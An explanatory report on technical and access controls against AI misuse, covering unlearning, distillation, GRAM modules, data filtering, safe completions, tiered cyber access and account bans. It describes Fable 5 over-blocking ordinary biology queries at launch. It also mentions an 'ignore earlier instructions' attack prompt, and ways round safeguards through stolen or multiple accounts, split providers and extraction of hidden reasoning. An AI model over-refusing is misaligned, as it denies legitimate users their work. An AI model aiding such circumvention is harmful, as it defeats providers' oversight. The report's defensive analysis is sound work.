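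A low score immediately after unlearning is weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge. A more informative test is to retrain the model on the subject and see whether it learns faster than a model that never knew it.

### Copying the unlearned model into a new one

If unlearning only hides knowledge that remains in a model, a developer could copy the model's behaviour into a new model that has never had the knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this idea by applying an unlearning method to a model, then training a new model with random weights to reproduce its outputs. The new model resisted relearning much better than the original did. It had learned from outputs that no longer showed the unwanted knowledge, so there was less for retraining to revive.

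The method depends on how well the first model was unlearned, because the new model copies anything that still shows in the first model's outputs. In a test that removed some arithmetic skills, distillation worked less well after RMU than after other unlearning methods. O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments used models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 training steps, one-twentieth as many steps as in their own attacks. Training a new model also takes much more computation than ordinary unlearning.

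*DUET* (2026) used distillation to make a model behave permanently as if it had an instruction not to discuss a subject. The subject was Harry Potter, and the attack was a prompt telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. A lower score means that the model revealed less:

| Model | Normal questions | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 40.6 |
| Original with the instruction | 4.5 | 37.6 |
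| Distilled model | 6.0 | 7.3 |

The distilled model resisted this attack because it had no instruction to ignore. The test used only one simple prompt and doesn't show whether the model would resist retraining.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach is to let the model learn the risky subject, but only in a part that the developer can delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea with a 0.7-billion-parameter model. During training, the researchers directed what the model learned from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", into a small set of neurons, which they later removed. Even after retraining on virology, the model's prediction error was 0.182 higher than normal on biological-risk text, compared with 0.032 higher on general text.

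*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used a related method to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The method was better than data filtering at removing biology while keeping other subjects, and it tolerated mistakes in the labels that identify risky text. But it needed more computation to reach the same general ability.

The most developed version is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues built in collaboration with Anthropic. Each layer of the model has a large shared part and a small module for each risky subject. The layer adds their outputs together:

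output = E₁(input) + m₂ × E₂(input) + … + m_N × E_N(input)

E₁ is the shared part, which is always on. The others are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the shared part and the virology module both help to predict the text. The module learns from all such material, but in the main experiment the shared part learned from only half of it, so most of the specialized knowledge ends up in the module. After training, the developer can leave the module on for a vaccine laboratory and turn it off for everyone else. With four modules, one model has 16 configurations (2⁴), whereas filtering would require a separate model for each.

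Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Turning off a module removed its subject about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data. An attacker who retrained the model on a small amount of relevant text recovered about as little as from a model trained on filtered data, but the same retraining mostly reversed an unlearning method that the researchers applied after training.

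GRAM removed more knowledge than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training text. They measured what remained as the share of normal training an ordinary model would need to become equally good at the removed subject, which was 60% for GRAM and 85% for filtering. Filtering leaves unlabelled virology papers in the training text, so the whole model learns from them. In GRAM, the virology module has already begun to specialize and probably absorbs much of their content.

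The 60% figure doesn't mean that the model could do 60% of a virologist's work, because general knowledge of language helps a model to predict any text. The retraining test was mild. It used about half a million tokens, while the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 600 times as many, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that none of the company's production models use GRAM and that the company isn't sure any ever will.

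### Refusals and safe completions

In typical refusal training, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with useful answers. They train the model to imitate these examples, then often use reinforcement learning to reward the responses they prefer. The model learns to recognize the kinds of request it should refuse, and a jailbreak works by making a harmful request look like something else.

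Refusals also work badly when the same question could be harmless or harmful. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. The user may be preparing a display or trying to build a bomb, and a model that must either answer fully or refuse has to guess the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues argue that people can therefore easily get around refusals by hiding their intentions.

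In August 2025, OpenAI introduced an alternative with GPT-5 that assesses the answer instead of the user. Training penalizes answers that break the company's safety rules, with larger penalties for worse violations, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. The model might explain the general principles of fireworks without giving the figures and steps needed to build a bomb. Its answer should therefore do less harm if it misjudges the user.

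OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer and substantially more helpful than o3, an earlier model with ordinary refusal training, and that GPT-5's remaining mistakes were less severe. The two models differed in many other ways, but OpenAI says that controlled experiments that isolated the new training gave similar results.

Safe completions still depend on the model not using what it has learned. Models differ in how well they resist pressure to use it. Timm and colleagues broke the safeguards on Grok and Gemini but not those on Claude or GPT. They tested whole services, including any filters around the model, so their results don't show how much the refusal training contributed. An attacker can run an open-weight model without those filters. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to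 TechInformed, they found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to attack computer systems. Moonshot has since released the weights.

Developers can combine refusals with filtering, although a model might be worse at recognizing a dangerous question on a subject it was never trained on. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model with placeholders refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

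Rathi and Radford think that the model with placeholders simply learned to refuse when a question contained unfamiliar words. If so, it would have trouble with finer distinctions. In another test, the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted to allow one and refuse the other might therefore have to leave both in the training text.

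### What legitimate users lose

Removing knowledge affects every user, including a virologist who wants to make a vaccine. A virologist who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but a model that lacks the knowledge may give a wrong answer. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Its developers could train it to refuse questions it lacks the knowledge to answer, but if they miss some, users may not notice the errors.

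GRAM could preserve the knowledge for approved users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler way to do this with a hosted model. The provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a library of restricted documents only when a trusted user asks. This takes advantage of the main weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use information in documents it is given. It wouldn't work with open weights, because anyone can connect a downloaded model to their own documents.

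The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering training data is more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower kinds of harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, whereas a model can write something insulting without any special knowledge. Image models seem to have a similar problem. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a model trained on 1.5 million web images still had an unsafe output rate of 23.1%, even though a filter had removed every picture it classed as unsafe. Models can apparently combine harmless elements into something harmful. Fine-tuning on only safe images raised the unsafe output rates further.

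### Rebuilding what the filter removed

A capable model might also work out missing facts from what it still knows. Readers of a post about *Deep Ignorance* argued that a model that knew chemistry well could describe an explosive it had never read about, and that the only sure way to prevent this would be to make the model worse at chemistry or reasoning. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to test this argument. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as an open question and notes research in which models inferred general knowledge from scattered pieces of information in their training text.

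O'Brien, who led the research for *Deep Ignorance*, has become more pessimistic about filtering. O'Brien (2026) wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open weights and that the paper may have painted "a too rosy picture". In 2025, he and his colleagues had argued that a model with a search tool would give an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could search for the same documents. By autumn 2026, he was using AI agents to run his experiments around the clock, and they helped him enormously even though he could write the code himself. An attacker who already has the right documents may likewise benefit just as much from a model that can read them and do the work. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models improve.

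### Hacking and ordinary programming

Dangerous knowledge is hardest to separate when it is also a useful skill. A programmer has to find and understand a security flaw before fixing it, and an attacker starts the same way. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate abilities that overlap this much. Their test of a cybersecurity module doesn't show whether it can be done, because the module was trained on research papers and the test measured how well the model predicted such papers. A model could get worse at predicting them and still be good at finding flaws in code.

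A recent Chinese model better illustrates the difficulty. On October 24, 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company had removed cybersecurity material from the training text and the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, while trying to keep the model good at programming. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement, the model still scored 81% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

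Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still succeeded about four times out of five. It also did better than Moonshot's previous model, so the gain in general ability outweighed the effect of filtering. For an attacker who can try again after a failure, an 81% success rate may be nearly as useful as 90.5%. O'Brien called the results "pretty weak" and worried that the headlines would make filtering sound more effective than it was.

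### From small models to large ones

Small experiments are good at showing cause and effect because researchers can train two models that differ only in the filter, which would be very expensive with the largest models. They can also train a series of models of different sizes and look for a trend. Several such series, including one with proteins, have found that filtering removes more from larger models.

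It is less clear how the trend continues in larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 600 times larger than the largest model that Roland and colleagues tested. Larger models learn more from each example, so the few risky documents that a filter misses may matter more. In an invented example, 100,000 documents teach a dangerous subject and the filter catches 99% of them. The remaining 1,000 may not be enough for a small model that needs 10,000 to learn the subject, but would be enough for a larger one that needs only 500. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear whether larger models will need more extensive filtering.

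The evidence on retraining is also mixed. Larger versions of Rathi and Radford's language models needed less text, as a share of their original training, to regain the lost knowledge, but in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models that share grew with model size.

OpenAI tested a larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion parameters. It filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the model's training text, then fine-tuned the finished model as an attacker might. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model still didn't reach the level of biological or hacking ability that OpenAI classes as "High". The attack was stronger than most outsiders could make because it used OpenAI's own training tools. But without an unfiltered version of the same model for comparison, nobody can tell whether the filter kept the model below that level or the model wasn't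 capable enough to reach it anyway.

The companies that could make this comparison at the largest scale publish little about their filtering. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies keep the details of pretraining secret for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims.

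## Deployment records of limiting who can use a capability

A developer that can't separate hacking from ordinary programming inside a model can leave both abilities in and limit who can use the model for hacking. Anthropic did this on November 9, 2026, when it released one model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

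### One model with two levels of access

When Fable's classifiers flag a request, a less capable model usually answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the usual substitute for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Fable and Mythos should perform alike on other subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific work.

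Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, and security specialists can apply for one if the safeguards block their work.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids |
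| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for review | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; the US government takes part |

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says individuals must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. This confirms who they are, but not what they intend to do. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence of security work, such as a testing accreditation. A small testing firm without accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, so a criminal can't register a company just before applying and qualify that way.

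An attacker could instead steal an approved user's login. Suppose 200 organizations each give 25 people access, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control of their account in a year. The formula for leaked films gives a 39% chance of at least one stolen account that year. Anthropic tries to reduce this risk by requiring background checks and company-controlled devices for the two higher tiers. Unlike a leaked film, a stolen account stops working once the provider closes it.

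### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as highly capable at cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). That month it also launched Trusted Access for Cyber with automated identity checks, and it later added tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access, with tiers named Blue and Red.

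Individuals seeking OpenAI's trusted cyber access go through government ID and "know your customer" checks, like those banks run on new clients. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 1, 2026, they have also needed a login credential tied to a physical device. Members without one return to standard access. For organizations, OpenAI makes their application answers part of the contract. A false answer could put the customer in breach, which probably worries a bank more than it worries a gang using a front company.

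OpenAI has a similar scheme for selected life-science institutions. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial projects.

### Staged release and a sudden suspension

Anthropic did not start with a public version. It widened access to its Mythos models in stages, with one reversal:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
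|---|---|
| April | About 50 organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing |
| June 2 | About 150 more, including water and power companies |
| June 9 | The public, through Fable 5; Glasswing members, through Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Nobody outside Anthropic, after a US government directive |
| By July 1 | The public again, and a set of approved US organizations |
| November 9 | The public, through Fable 5.2; vetted organizations, through Mythos 5.2 |

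The figures for Glasswing come from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The project's aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). At the patching rate in the earlier example, three-quarters of vulnerable computers would be protected in the two months from April to June, but only against flaws that the participants had found.

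Anthropic decided quickly to end the first stage. When it announced the June 2 expansion, it wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later, it described Fable 5's safeguards as robust enough. An outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, although British government testers had made progress towards one.

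Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after the release because of a US export-control directive (Bike4Mind, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*). A jailbreak technique had prompted the controls, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Dozens of security practitioners told CyberScoop that the controls were misguided. The suspension showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model from everyone at once. Fable returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

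Restricting one model also becomes less useful as other models improve. In Anthropic's published results, Mythos 5.1, released in September, scored 61.7% and 78.3% on two cybersecurity tests. By November, the company's cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% and 81.3% on the same tests with its safeguards off. Restricting Mythos 5.1 therefore achieves little unless Anthropic also restricts that ability in Opus.

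### Giving people results instead of the model

Since August, Anthropic has also let some people benefit from Mythos without being able to give it instructions. Its Claude Security product scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer can't ask the model behind it to write an attack. Partner companies are building similar products.

This removes most opportunities for a jailbreak, but the permitted output can still be dangerous. A fix shows a skilled reader where the flaw was, so an attacker who sees the fix early could work out how to exploit computers that haven't installed it. The product's safety therefore depends on customers scanning only code they own and installing fixes promptly.

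### Why account controls can act after a miss

Closing an account can't take back an answer, but it prevents the next one, which can be worth more if a project needs many of them. Suppose that each useful answer carries a probability d that the provider notices the misuse and closes the account. The chance of getting m answers without being caught is:

(1 − d)^m

If a detector has a 5% chance of catching each request, a person who needs one answer has a 95% chance of escaping notice. That chance falls to 60% for ten answers and 8% for 50. A weak detector can therefore stop most long projects.

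Account bans also make filters more effective. If a classifier blocks a technique 99% of the time, an attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed. If the provider closes an account after five blocked attempts, the chance of success per account is about 5% (1 − 0.99^5), so the attacker would need 20 accounts on average. Opening 20 free accounts would barely slow them down, but 20 government IDs with matching faces are much harder to get. This may be the main benefit of identity checks, because it doesn't depend on judging anyone's intentions.

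A provider can detect a project spread over many requests only if it keeps information about earlier ones. Since June, Anthropic has by default kept all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days for this purpose. An attacker who sends one request a month might still escape detection, unless the provider keeps a record of suspicious activity for longer than it keeps the conversations.

Many companies don't want a provider to keep their data. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an option for them that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated monitoring continues, but the customer's staff do any human review by default. This suits a bank with one dishonest employee, but it is less suited to a company that is a front for criminals, because that company's own staff would review the alarms.

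### Where account controls fail

A ban comes too late if the person needs only one answer. Someone who already has a laboratory and lacks a single step can still use that answer after being banned, much as the recipient of a vanishing message can still use what they read. The ban does prevent follow-up questions.

People can get around bans by using several accounts. If each answer has a 5% chance of leading to a ban (d = 5%) and the provider can't link the accounts, a person collecting 50 answers would lose only two or three accounts on average and would keep every answer already received. Providers can look for shared payment cards, devices or wording, but an attacker can vary these too.

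A person can also divide the work between companies. If they ask one provider about equipment and another about materials, neither has the whole conversation, and a ban by one doesn't stop them from using the other. It would help if companies shared reports of banned users, but a researcher wrongly banned by one might then lose access to all of them.

Restrictions also hinder people who mean no harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and expected this to frustrate legitimate users. An update in August cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%, so most of the blocked requests had been acceptable by Anthropic's revised standard. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new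 AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting at launch.

Companies also gain power by choosing who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anyone it turns down can apply again after seven days.

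### Estimating misuse that nobody noticed

The companies have published detailed entry rules but few results. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to another model. This figure measures inconvenience to users, but it doesn't separate attackers from innocent users. Anthropic also reported that the cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1 intervened about 60% less often per programming session, partly because the company had started to allow searches for software flaws. Figures on rejected applicants, approved users later caught misusing their access, and bans reversed on appeal would be more informative, but they are scarce.

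Even a complete count of bans would be hard to interpret. More bans could mean more attackers, better detection or more users banned by mistake. The count would also leave out people who give up when they see the ID check and people who succeed unnoticed.

A provider could better estimate how many attackers it misses by hiring testers to pose as attackers. If it caught 80 out of 100 testers, and its 400 real bans were all correct, there would be about 500 attackers in total (400 / 0.8), of whom 100 escaped. But real attackers may hide better than testers. If the provider caught only 20% of them, the same 400 bans would imply 2,000 attackers, of whom 1,600 escaped.

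Outsiders also have to trust the company's judgement about which capabilities need restricting. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the company's next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that such assessments are "a function of vibes", and asked what test result would have crossed the threshold.

### Open weights can't be recalled

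All these controls depend on the developer keeping the model's weights private. Anyone who has the weights can run and retrain the model without the provider's accounts, filters or records. Once someone has downloaded published weights, the developer can't take them back, much as it can't take back an answer it has displayed. It can change the licence or delete the file from its website, but it can't do what Anthropic did on June 12.

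A model's size limits who can run a copy of it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, and running it at a useful speed requires expensive hardware. Most people would rent the hardware or use a company that hosts the model, and both kinds of provider can check their customers. A government or a large criminal group could buy its own hardware. Falling hardware costs and better compression will let more people run the same model.

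The case for open release is nevertheless strong. The June suspension cut off every Fable and Mythos customer, including hospitals and software maintainers with no connection to the jailbreak, while people running open models on their own machines kept their access. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only a set of US organizations could use it, so foreign defenders had to wait. An open model also lets a company analyze confidential code without sending it to anyone, and lets researchers inspect the weights and test safeguards in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow.

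These benefits don't require every model to be open from the first day. If equally capable weights are already public, another release adds little danger and the case for openness is strong. The case is weakest for the first model with a new and dangerous ability, because nobody yet knows how well defences will work and published weights can't be recalled. A developer can keep such a model hosted for a time and publish the weights later.

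### Distillation

Keeping weights private doesn't prevent a rival from copying some of what a model can do. The rival can use distillation, training its own model on the strong model's saved answers to a large number of questions. A common training method penalizes the new model according to the probability it gives each token of the saved answer:

loss = −log(probability of the correct token)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.3 if the new model gives the original's next token a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if it gives it 90%. Training to reduce this loss over billions of tokens pushes the new model to write as the original does. The copier never obtains the original weights, and the copy is usually worse, but it is a working model that the copier owns and can release.

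Output filters are poorly suited to stopping distillation, because each answer can be harmless mathematics or code, and the harm comes from collecting many of them to train another model. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that it had found large-scale attempts to distill Claude for competing models in authoritarian countries. Fable 5 therefore has a classifier for distillation that routes suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so someone trying to copy the model still receives answers, but from a weaker one.

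In September, Anthropic added that distillation often operates on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. It didn't say how many accounts or stolen answers there were in total, and it has a commercial interest in discouraging imitators as well as a safety concern. Closing accounts sooner reduces how much a copier can collect. In a hypothetical case, 2,000 accounts that each collect 100 answers a day would gather six million in 30 days. If the provider closed them all after ten days, the copier would still have two million answers to train on.

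The most valuable text for someone trying to copy a model may be the reasoning it writes before its final answer, because that shows how to reach the answer. Companies therefore have a reason to hide the raw reasoning, and OpenAI has done so since it introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, partly for competitive reasons.

According to Anthropic, hiding Claude's thinking on the screen did not stop distillers from extracting it. Programs send the earlier conversation back with each request, and distillers edited that conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking. Anthropic blocked this technique for accounts created from Fable 5.1's launch onwards. It left existing accounts alone to avoid disrupting customers, and plans to extend the block to them with future models.

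Withholding a model's reasoning protects it better than deleting it after display, but users lose a way to check the model's work. A company could show a summary instead, but users would have to trust that it left out nothing important.
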